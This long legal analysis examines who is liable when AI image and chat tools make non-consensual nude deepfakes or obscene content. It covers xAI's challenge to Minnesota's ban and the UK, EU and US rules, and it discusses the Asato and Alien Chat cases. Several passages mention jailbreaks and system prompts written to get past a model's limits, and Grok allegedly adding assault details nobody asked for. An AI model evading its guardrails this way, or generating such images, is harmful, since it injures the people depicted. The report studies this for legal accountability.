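On consent, Minnesota says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera, and that the law only stops her from using a dangerous tool to make it. It says that satirists can use Photoshop, and argues that parody is exempt anyway because the law covers only images realistic enough to be believed. That argument works for an image of a politician with a cartoon wrestler's body, but probably not for an image of a politician with a plausible bare chest.

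Minnesota's argument that other laws are not enough is stronger. Laws against distributing fake nudes help only after someone has found the picture, reported it and identified a culprit the courts can reach. At a legislative hearing in February, three women said a man they had trusted made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. The state argues that the injury happens when the tool makes the image, whether or not anyone shares it.

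Minnesota's reply on strict liability is weaker. The state argues that xAI clearly knows how to identify illegal use of Grok, since it has sent more than 70,000 reports to the clearing house in 2026, yet has failed to stop it. That may be a good reason to find xAI careless, but it does not explain why a careful company should also be liable.

The state benefits from the kind of challenge xAI has brought. xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law before anyone has enforced it, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity or CSAM made from photographs of real children, and Minnesota's highest court has upheld a ban on distributing private sexual images without consent. The state says xAI has given only a few examples of innocent pictures and no evidence of how common they are.

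### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional. The district court's rulings were about timing and irreparable harm, meaning injury that a later judgment could not put right.

On 29 July, three days before the law took effect, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on 31 July (*Order*, 2026). The governor had signed the law nearly three months earlier, and the judge thought the delay suggested "that harm is not immediate".

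In the second ruling, on 4 September, Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law for the rest of the case. He wrote that he did not doubt xAI would have acted faster if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favour. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits.

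xAI appealed the same day to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. On 2 October that court granted an injunction while it considers the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes.

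Appeals judges normally consider a company's chance of success before they grant such a request, so the order is encouraging for xAI. But the judges gave no reasons, so nobody outside the court can tell whether they doubted the law or only Frank's view of the delay. The appeal was undecided when Kosseff wrote on 4 November, and no decision had been reported by early December. The state's motion to dismiss the case is also pending.

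### A different Grok for Minnesota

xAI did not wait for the courts before changing its product. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company says it disabled the nudification capability for users in the state and added location controls to Grok Imagine. It also reported moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota. If its filters had been stopping 500 of every 10,000 prompts, for example, a rise of 10% would bring that to 550. The company has not shown how many of the extra refusals were of lawful requests.

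These changes seem inconsistent with xAI's position that its rules and safeguards already prevented nudification everywhere. Either the old safeguards let some of it through or the new ones also block pictures that only Minnesota forbids, such as realistic swimwear edits, and both may be true. Minnesota's lawyers pointed to xAI's statement that it can switch the feature off selectively, because this suggests that complying is less burdensome than the company fears.

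Blocking users in Minnesota doesn't fully protect people who live there, since a man in Wisconsin can still upload a photograph of a woman in Minneapolis. The law allows her to sue in Minnesota because she lives there, so a filter based on the user's location may not fully protect xAI either. It is unclear whether the company kept the restrictions after the October injunction.

### Britain, the EU and the Take It Down Act

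Britain's ban is narrower. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 created an offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which ministers said targets tools designed to create intimate images without consent. A company that sells a general image generator with working guardrails has not designed it for that purpose, so its safeguards would help keep it outside the offence. An operator that advertises "undress anyone" could not avoid liability by adding a consent box.

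The EU's rule falls between the British and Minnesotan ones. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to add such tools to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and companies must comply by 2 December. The agreed ban covers systems sold to make CSAM or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such output, which extends it to general-purpose products like Grok. Deployers, as the Act defines them, may not use a system to make these images, but private users are left to national criminal law.

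The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, does not ban any tool. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes, or to threaten to do so. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The Act would not have helped the South Carolina woman whose picture stayed on X until the third day, because the picture showed her in a bikini, without the uncovered body parts that the Act requires.

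| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who is bound | Do reasonable safeguards protect a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota nudification law | In force from 1 August; on hold since 2 October during xAI's appeal | Owners and controllers of services; anyone who advertises them | No express defence |
| UK offence | Enacted 29 April; ministers set the starting date | People and companies that make or supply tools designed for the purpose | Not as a formal defence, but they help to show that the tool had another purpose |
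| EU prohibited practice | Agreed in May; companies to comply by 2 December | Providers, and deployers who use a system this way | Yes for general-purpose systems; no for systems sold to make such images |
| US Take It Down Act | In force; removal duty since 19 May | People who publish the images; platforms that host them | Not relevant to making images; platforms must comply reasonably with removal requests |

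The four laws would treat the same guardrail failure differently. Suppose a user finds a new jailbreak, gets a well-protected chatbot to make a realistic nude of a colleague, and keeps the picture to himself. If Minnesota's law survives, the chatbot's owner could owe up to $500,000 to the state and damages to the colleague. The EU ban would not apply to the company if its safety measures were reasonable, and the British offence would not apply because nobody designed the chatbot to make such images. The Take It Down Act would not apply to anyone, because the user never published the picture.

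If the same man had used a purpose-built nudifier app, its operator would be breaking the law in Minnesota, Britain and the EU once their bans were in force. xAI's proposed safe harbour for companies acting in good faith would move Minnesota's law closer to the European one. It would also require a court to decide whether the company's safeguards were good enough, which Minnesota had tried to avoid.

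## What do EU and UK rules ask of developers and deployers?

The EU's ban on nudification systems began to apply on 2 December 2026, but fines under it go to the state. A woman depicted in an image made by a banned app needs another law to claim compensation. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December, settle in the victim's favour several questions still disputed in American courts, but they exclude much of the harm that a sexual deepfake does. Victims may do better with privacy and data protection law, which a British MP is now testing against xAI in London.

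### When a guardrail failure makes a product defective

The revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) replaces a directive from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so nobody can bring a claim under it over the images Grok made in the winter of 2025–26. It will cover a model released in 2027, and probably an older one that its developer substantially modifies after the deadline.

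Software counts as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. Information is not a product, so a victim has to argue that the generator, not the fake picture, is defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. So xAI could not defend itself merely by pointing out that its terms forbid users to undress people.

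A company could dispute what counts as foreseeable misuse. The directive's examples are a worker who loses concentration and a child acting as children typically do, neither of whom is committing a crime. One explanatory paragraph limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", but that paragraph deals with obvious malfunctions, such as exploding bottles. Elsewhere, the directive provides that a company's liability is not reduced because a third party helped cause the damage. Its example is someone who exploits a security flaw, which is as deliberate as using a jailbreak.

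The victim would still have to show that the generator was less safe than the public could expect. This is probably true of a generator that makes fake nude images of strangers on request, but may not be true of one that does so only after a specialist has spent a weekend getting around its guardrails. If she succeeds, the company can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the user. It would have to pay for all the damage that the directive covers, and could then try to recover some of the money from the user. In California, by contrast, a company that is 30% at fault may pay only 30% of the damages for distress.

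Many European countries lack discovery rules as broad as America's, and the directive partly fills that gap. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile records that don't yet exist in that form. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

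The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She can establish that difficulty without explaining how the model works. The company can rebut these presumptions, for example with logs showing that its filter blocked the user's requests eleven times.

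### Two manufacturers and one victim

Under the directive, if a defective model makes an app defective, the app company and the model's developer are both liable, and the victim can recover her whole loss from either. If the app company pays, it may then pursue the developer for a share under national law. Neither company can use a contract to reduce what it owes the victim, but a contract can affect how they divide the compensation between them. For example, an app company may agree in advance not to pursue a small software firm.

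The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the app's design or the app company's instructions. An app that rewords refused requests until the model complies would be an example. This is close to the American rule on component parts, except that in Europe the developer has the burden of proof.

The directive may also help a victim who cannot find the app's operator, which is the Tennessee teenagers' difficulty. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative inside the EU can be liable. If the victim can't identify any of these, she can ask the app's distributor, which becomes liable itself if it doesn't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. App stores would presumably argue that they are intermediaries, not distributors. Online platforms are liable in this way only if they lead the average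 consumer to believe that they, or someone under their control, are supplying the product.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university lab that gives away an image model is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for defects in both the model and the app. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it also counts as its manufacturer.

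Stability AI might find the open-source exemption harder to use because it is a business and its original licence for Stable Diffusion prohibited certain uses. The directive describes open-source licences as ones that leave everybody free to run and change the software. Among its other defences, Stability AI could try to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, because somebody else created it by retraining the model.

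Another provision could matter to companies that sell filters. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must take into account its failure to do so. If an app company bought a separate image filter and it failed, a victim could argue that the filter was a defective component. She would still have to show that the public could expect better, and a miss rate of one in a hundred, though poor for a smoke alarm, might be rather good for an image classifier.

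### Is humiliation the right kind of damage?

All these advantages apply only if the victim suffered death or personal injury, damage to property, or loss of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm, but only if it is "medically recognised". According to the explanatory text, the harm should affect the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves.

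Two classmates could therefore suffer the same abuse and have different rights. If one is diagnosed with depression and has therapy, she can claim its cost and any lost earnings, plus compensation for her suffering where national law provides it. The other is humiliated, stays away from school for a month and worries for years that the picture will resurface. Without a diagnosis, she has no claim under the directive, although she may have one under other laws.

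This is a strange result for nudification, since the main injury is exposure and loss of control over one's own body, and illness is a possible consequence. It also gives victims a reason to seek a diagnosis early. The distress the South Carolina woman describes in her suit against xAI might or might not qualify. She faces much the same difficulty under American law, so treating software as a product solves less of the problem than one might expect.

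In 2022 the European Commission proposed another directive that might have helped victims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have covered fault-based claims for any harm that national law compensates, including injuries to privacy. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about "high-risk" AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. The withdrawal probably made little difference to deepfake victims, because the AI Act does not normally class image generators as high-risk and victims would still have had to prove fault.

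The new product rules don't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old directive. It is doubtful whether the Act covers software that a customer only uses online.

### What the AI Act asks of each company

The AI Act mostly sets duties that companies must meet before any harm occurs. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing it more fully on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Act sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products.

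| Role | Main duties that bear on image generators |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model; tell app companies what it can and can't do; publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, also carry out adversarial tests and reduce large-scale risks |
| Company that sells an app built on the model | Mark output so that software can recognise it as artificial; tell people they are dealing with an AI; take reasonable measures against the sexual images the Act bans |
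| Company that modifies the model | The model developer's duties, for the modified part, if the modification is large enough |
| Professional user, whom the Act calls a deployer | Label deepfakes; don't use the system to make the banned images |

The duty to inform app companies could prevent some misunderstandings about who is filtering the output. But a developer can accurately tell an app company that its model generates images of naked people and leave the filtering to that company. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from much of the documentation duty unless their models are among the most powerful.

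The rule on modification does not cover the people who do the most damage to guardrails, because stripping out a model's refusals can take very little computing power. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an image model that took 10²⁴ calculations to train, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²³. Retraining it for a few hours on one good graphics card, which can be enough to teach it a new kind of picture, takes roughly 10¹⁸, about 330,000 times less than the threshold. Someone who stays below the threshold and sells an app built on the modified model becomes the provider of an AI system and is subject to the nudification ban, but has none of a model developer's duties.

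Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. Marks and labels help against fraud and political fakes because people are less likely to believe a picture they know is artificial. They do less for a schoolgirl whose classmates share a nude of her that they already know is fake.

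A victim can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but the Act gives her no right to damages. The Act can still help her claim damages under other laws. If a company broke the ban by selling an image generator without reasonable safety measures, she could ask a court to presume that the product was defective. The company would probably answer that the ban protects dignity and privacy, not health, so it is not aimed at the damage that the Product Liability Directive compensates. German law also allows claims for breach of a statute meant to protect individuals, but the German courts would have to decide whether the AI Act's ban is such a statute.

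### The investigations of X

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, so the European Commission's Grok case is against X, over how it managed its risks. The Commission opened the case on 26 January 2026, and its notice, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), lists two duties. X had to assess and reduce the risks Grok created, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. It also had to send the Commission a specific risk assessment before adding any Grok feature that critically changed those risks.

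The Commission had already asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts that summer, IT-Online reports. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal Grok documents until the end of the year, according to *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* (Tsimitakis, 2026).

X's own annual risk reports may be the best evidence against it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three reports assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each version of Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, and that a platform shouldn't be free to choose which of its services to assess. X could respond that Grok belongs to xAI and is a separate service. Vergnolle's view seems clearly right for @Grok, which posts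 pictures in X's own threads, but more debatable for Grok's separate app.

The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, and the Commission had not fined X over Grok. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. X did receive a €120 million fine in December 2025, for reasons unrelated to fake nudes. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) attributes it to the network's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and IT-Online adds failings over advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July, but X is asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X.

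Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new nudification ban when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. The delay makes this a fair question, but the two laws cover different things. A nudifier app that keeps its pictures private is not a large platform, so pursuing the case against X more vigorously would not affect it. Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act also lets a platform's users seek compensation for damage a breach has caused them.

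In Britain, the regulator Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open after almost eleven months, with no provisional finding and no fine. Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to the database Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes reach pornography that X was supposed to block. X fixed the problem, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

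X has to take proportionate measures to stop people encountering illegal content, such as CSAM and fake intimate images, and to remove it quickly once it knows the content is there. Because the measures only have to be proportionate, one failure does not prove a breach. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block the site.

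The Online Safety Act has a large gap, though, because it was designed for search engines, pornography sites and services where people share content with each other. In February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. X's duties applied when @Grok posted a fake picture in a public thread, but if a man made the same picture in Grok's own app, they would apply only if he uploaded it to X. Pornographic output does require age checks, but these don't protect the woman depicted.

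Data protection law has no such gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, is investigating X and xAI over how xAI developed Grok and how the companies offered it to the public.

### Asato v. xAI

Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London in June 2026. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm not reported to be involved, believes it is the first claim in English law over intimate deepfakes. Asato sued the company rather than the people who typed the prompts. She explains why in Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*, arguing that Grok's ability to make such pictures is "not an accident, nor misuse" but a design choice.

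She had publicly criticised Grok on 6 January. From around 11 January, users began asking it for sexual images of her, and the next day she posted that she did not consent. One image showed her in a bikini. Her most serious complaint is about a video, made from a television interview, that shows a group of men sexually assaulting her. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, she alleges that the video included details no user had asked for, such as her clothes being pulled up.

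If she can prove that, xAI will find it much harder to call Grok a neutral tool, because the user can't have been the author of something he never requested. xAI might reply that every generator fills in details, and that anyone who asks for an assault can expect it to add some. The court would need to see the prompts, because xAI would have a reasonable argument if the user asked for a violent sexual scene, but almost none if he asked only for a video of her with some men.

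Like the South Carolina woman, Asato relies on Grok's system prompt, which she says also included the instruction to "assume good intent". She alleges that xAI had weakened earlier filters as well.

Her first claim is for misuse of private information. English courts ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether someone else's freedom of expression outweighs it. xAI could object that a fake nude reveals nothing true about her body and that the image came from a public interview. The first objection is not very strong, because the Court of Appeal held in 2006, in a case about the singer Loreena McKennitt, that the test is whether the information is private, not whether it is true.

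The second claim is under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation. An identifiable picture of a person is her personal data. A "controller", which decides why and how to use that data, must have a lawful basis, use it fairly and build protection into its systems. Asato alleges that xAI was the controller for Grok's design, training and instructions, and for the images it published. xAI may argue that each user decided what to do with her picture. But the regulation exempts people who use data for purely personal purposes, not the companies that supply the means. Someone using Grok at home might therefore fall outside data protection law while xAI falls within it, which is the reverse of the company's position that only users are responsible.

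Data protection law suits the injury better than product liability does. British law expressly allows compensation for distress, so Asato does not need a medical diagnosis. A controller can avoid liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, but xAI would find that hard to prove for a picture generated on its own computers.

She wants a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and damages, including aggravated damages, which English courts award when a defendant's conduct has made the injury worse. She has also asked the court to order xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making more or training on her data. Her lawyers had already got the original images removed.

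The last part of that order would be hard to carry out. Blocking her name is easy, but users can upload a photograph without naming her. xAI would need to keep some record of her face, which is sensitive data, to recognise her in every upload, and the filter would still miss some pictures. A judge could more sensibly order xAI to refuse to undress or sexualise any real person, and to test that the refusal works. This would protect her without a special database. A court in Amsterdam already imposed a ban in the Netherlands in March, JURIST reports.

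xAI had not filed a defence by late July. The Next Web's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* suggests that a loss for Asato would confirm that responsibility stops at the user. That goes too far. A judge could reject her claim because these particular laws don't fit, or because she couldn't prove what the users typed, without deciding whether xAI had been negligent. A win could also be narrow if it rested on the details that nobody requested.

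### Are Grok's pictures xAI's own statements?

A Munich court ruled in 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are Google's own statements. An ordinary search result directs the reader to someone else's words, but Google's model writes the Overview and may produce a sentence that appears on none of the source websites. If that sentence is false, it makes little sense to expect the person it harms to find another author to hold responsible.

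This reasoning fits @Grok's public posts well, because xAI operates the account and xAI's model writes its posts. In 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false claim that @Grok posted about Campact, a German campaign group.

This reasoning is harder to apply to pictures that users request. Someone who types an ordinary question into Google doesn't supply the false answer, but a man who uploads a photograph of his colleague and asks for a picture of her without clothes supplies both the victim and the unlawful idea. xAI can argue that the user chose the content of this picture, whereas Google chose the content of its Overview. It can't make that argument about the details that Asato says nobody asked for, which are much more like an Overview.

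As with the South Carolina woman's defamation claim, a picture may also contain no false statement if viewers can see the request beside it, but it can still harm the woman it shows. German law gives people separate rights over their own image and private life, so a victim there need not prove that xAI stated anything.

The ruling may be more useful against a defence that platforms use and xAI might try. The Digital Services Act protects a hosting company from liability for information its users provide, as long as the company does not know the information is illegal and acts quickly once it does. If a picture is xAI's own content, that protection does not apply, even if the user is also liable. The Munich ruling supports treating generated output as the company's own content, but it does not bind other courts, and it leaves open how much of a picture a user has to specify before a court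 should treat it as the user's content.

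## Can a provider commit a crime when a user makes illegal content?

If a generated picture is the company's own content, a prosecutor may ask whether someone at the company has also committed a crime. A crime is usually much harder to prove than negligence, because the prosecutor generally has to show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant did something the law forbids and had the state of mind the offence requires. For CSAM, that state of mind is normally knowledge or intent, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

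It can also be hard to say whose state of mind counts. An engineer may have known that a filter was failing, while the chief executive who approved the launch did not. Under American federal law, a company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. In France, a company is liable for offences that its managers or representatives commit on its behalf. In Germany, where companies cannot commit crimes, a prosecutor has to find a person who knew enough and was responsible for the decision.

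### Helper or main offender?

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues applied German law to a hypothetical image model, with a list of facts about it that they could vary. They use "provider" to mean the person legally responsible for the model, who may be a researcher, an independent programmer or a company's legal representative.

In the starting case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model, runs it at home and deliberately uses it to make realistic CSAM. He is the main offender, and the provider might be guilty of aiding him, which carries a lower sentence.

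Once an image has been generated, a provider who knowingly lets users share CSAM through an app may be aiding its distribution. The provider could become a main offender if the app itself publishes the pictures, as @Grok published its output. Someone who sells users' histories, knowing that they contain CSAM, could also be a main offender.

Publishing a model is an act, while leaving a service running after learning about abuse looks more like an omission. In Germany, an omission is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result. The distinction is fairly weak for a hosted model, because the provider's computers keep generating the images. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues add that deciding to reject safeguards because of their cost could be evidence of an act.

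### What the provider must have known or accepted

German law requires only "conditional intent", meaning that the provider recognises that someone may well make CSAM and accepts this, even without wanting it to happen. Someone who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that it won't happen is only negligent, and negligence is not enough for this offence. A conviction can therefore depend on whether an executive accepted the risk or seriously trusted the company's filters to prevent the crime.

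Executives rarely write down the first of those thoughts, so prosecutors have to infer it from the circumstances. A provider's technical expertise counts against it, because an expert will struggle to claim that misuse never seemed likely. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that even a clause forbidding CSAM can be evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The clause shows foresight, but it seems poor evidence of acceptance unless the provider did nothing to enforce it.

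German courts have also been cautious about convicting people who provide ordinary business services. In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case about bank staff who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously. It held that someone in that position normally aids a crime only if he knows the customer is set on committing one, or sees so high a risk that he is in effect backing an obvious offender. If courts applied this rule to image models, it would largely protect the provider of a general-purpose model but not the operator of a service that mostly attracted offenders.

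| Design or release choice | Effect on the provider's criminal risk in Germany |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art safeguards | Lower: aiding is unlikely if the remaining risk is tolerable |
| Missing or outdated safeguards | Higher: they may indicate that the provider accepted the risk |
| Nudity as a stated purpose | Higher: it can help to prove intent; a stated CSAM purpose makes intent clear |
| Hosting the model instead of publishing the weights | Mixed: the provider can fix or stop the service, but learns more about misuse and then has to act |
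| Another company modifies the model | Mostly shifts to that company, though the original developer may still be liable |
| Keeping the servers abroad | Little change: German law can reach CSAM offences anywhere in the world |

### The same model, before and after a warning

Suppose a company publishes a downloadable model in March with the best safeguards then available. In April a man downloads it and finds a way to make CSAM with it. The company has no control over his copy, so the relevant time is when he downloaded it. The safeguards were still state of the art then, so the company's chief executive is unlikely to be guilty of aiding him.

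Now suppose that in May a child-protection charity shows the chief executive that a simple prompt gets past the safeguards. She decides that a fix would cost too much and leaves the model on the download page. In June a second man downloads it and uses that prompt to make CSAM.

The warning doesn't affect her liability for the April download, because the crime requires that she had the intent when she made the model available to that user. The case over the June download is much stronger, because she was still supplying the model and knew that the safeguards didn't work. An email about the cost of the fix might be the best evidence that she accepted the consequences. A conviction still wouldn't be certain, because she could argue that she never expected anyone to find the prompt, or that offering a general-purpose model to the public is ordinary business.

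The test of the safeguards applies anew to every request to a hosted model. If the company had hosted this one, any CSAM the first man made after the May warning could therefore count against her. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless recommend hosting, because it lets a provider repair the model or shut it down.

They knew of no pending criminal case against a provider, but a court in China had already convicted two people over what their chatbot wrote for users.

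### The Alien Chat case

Alien Chat, launched in June 2023, was a companion app in which people talked to AI characters. Its makers connected it to language models from foreign companies and wrote the system prompt. They were therefore deployers, although news reports call them developers.

In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced two providers of an AI app, one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, for producing obscene material for profit. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits, which let it keep producing obscene text. The Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) adds that they promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for their creators.

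The app had about 116,000 registered users, and about 24,000 of them had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan. Police examined 12,495 passages of chat from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. The obscene passages came from 141 of the 150 users, so it would be hard for the makers to argue that obscene chat was a rare misuse of the product.

The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) sets out the defence. The main defendant's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said his client had edited the prompt only to make the chatbot more intelligent and more responsive to users' emotional needs. He argued that the foreign models were prone to sexual answers anyway, that the chats were private, and that users had steered them towards sexual content. Zhou also thought the authorities should have issued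 a warning first. The wording of the prompt made his case difficult, because it instructed the model to expect "explicit sexual content".

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had at most helped users to make pornography, and that prosecutors had not charged the users. This would be a serious problem under the German analysis, because no one can be guilty of helping without a main offender. In China, someone who has a sexual conversation with a chatbot for his own pleasure commits neither of the usual pornography offences, which require profit or distribution. The court could therefore convict the developers only as producers in their own right.

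The appeal court in Shanghai held a hearing in January 2026, adjourned it to get expert opinions on the technology, and held another in May. 刘 (2026) reports in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* that the court's final judgment, on 3 December, kept the sentences the same but changed the offence to producing and distributing obscene material for profit. The change suggests that the judges regarded sending the text to paying users as distribution, even though each chat was private.

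A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, gave fuller reasons in a similar case about images. Six people, led by a former AI programmer at a large games company, had jailbroken a model and sold access to it. Their service made more than 370,000 still pictures and earned $24,000. They argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output, so their conduct directly caused it. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), in the legal newspaper 法治日报, reports that the six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None appealed.

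The judge in charge of the Yuyao case rejected "technical neutrality" as an excuse, but she thought courts should not let the number of pictures inflate a sentence when one click can produce so many. She would also distinguish pictures that spread publicly from those that stay in a closed chat.

In both cases, the defendants had deliberately removed the guardrails. The courts' reasoning would not easily extend to a company whose filter was merely too weak. China also bans pornography in general, including sexual text that would be legal in Germany or the United States.

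### The French inquiry into X and Grok

The French investigation began in January 2025 with complaints that X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. Prosecutors widened it in November, after Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and again in January 2026 because of the sexual deepfakes. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the sequence of events. After searching X's Paris offices, prosecutors asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April. Musk did not appear, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

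On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who gather evidence both for and against a suspect and then decide whether to order a trial. The suspected offences listed by the prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) include publishing algorithm-generated sexual content that reproduces a person's image without consent, and complicity in possessing and distributing pornographic images of minors. Others concern personal data, the algorithm and Holocaust denial.

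Under French law, an accomplice has to help knowingly, so the CSAM accusation will depend on what people at the companies knew. The prosecutors did not describe the deepfake offence as complicity, which fits @Grok rather well because the companies' own account published the pictures. The prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

They asked the judges to place X Corp., xAI, its holding company, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. Judges can do this when they find serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but a formal investigation is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. If the suspects do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect.

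The judges had apparently not taken this step by late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling for it in a book due out on 2 September. No such decision had been reported by early December. In June, e-Enfance's *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026) announced that a child-protection association had joined the case as a civil party, a status that lets it see the file and seek compensation.

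X calls the allegations "baseless", and Musk has called the search a "political attack". CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026) reports that the prosecutors also suspect someone stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock-market listing. Proof of that would be strong evidence of intent, but it may be difficult to get. Many of the relevant records are presumably in the United States, where justice officials have refused to help the investigators, according to a report that Musk welcomed.

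The discovery in June that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes may help the prosecutors more. By then several governments had warned the companies, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. The companies can answer that they kept improving the safeguards, which is some evidence that they did not accept the result.

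### Could an American company "know"?

American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute, receive or possess CSAM. It also punishes anyone who knowingly produces CSAM by altering a picture of an identifiable child, if the person intends to distribute it. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that a distributor must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor.

An AI company's servers arguably carry out the physical part of these offences whenever they make an illegal picture and send it to a user, but usually no employee has seen the picture. Suppose a company makes 50 million pictures a week, and its own audit estimates that one in a million is CSAM. The company can be practically certain that it will make some illegal pictures next week, probably around 50, without knowing which ones.

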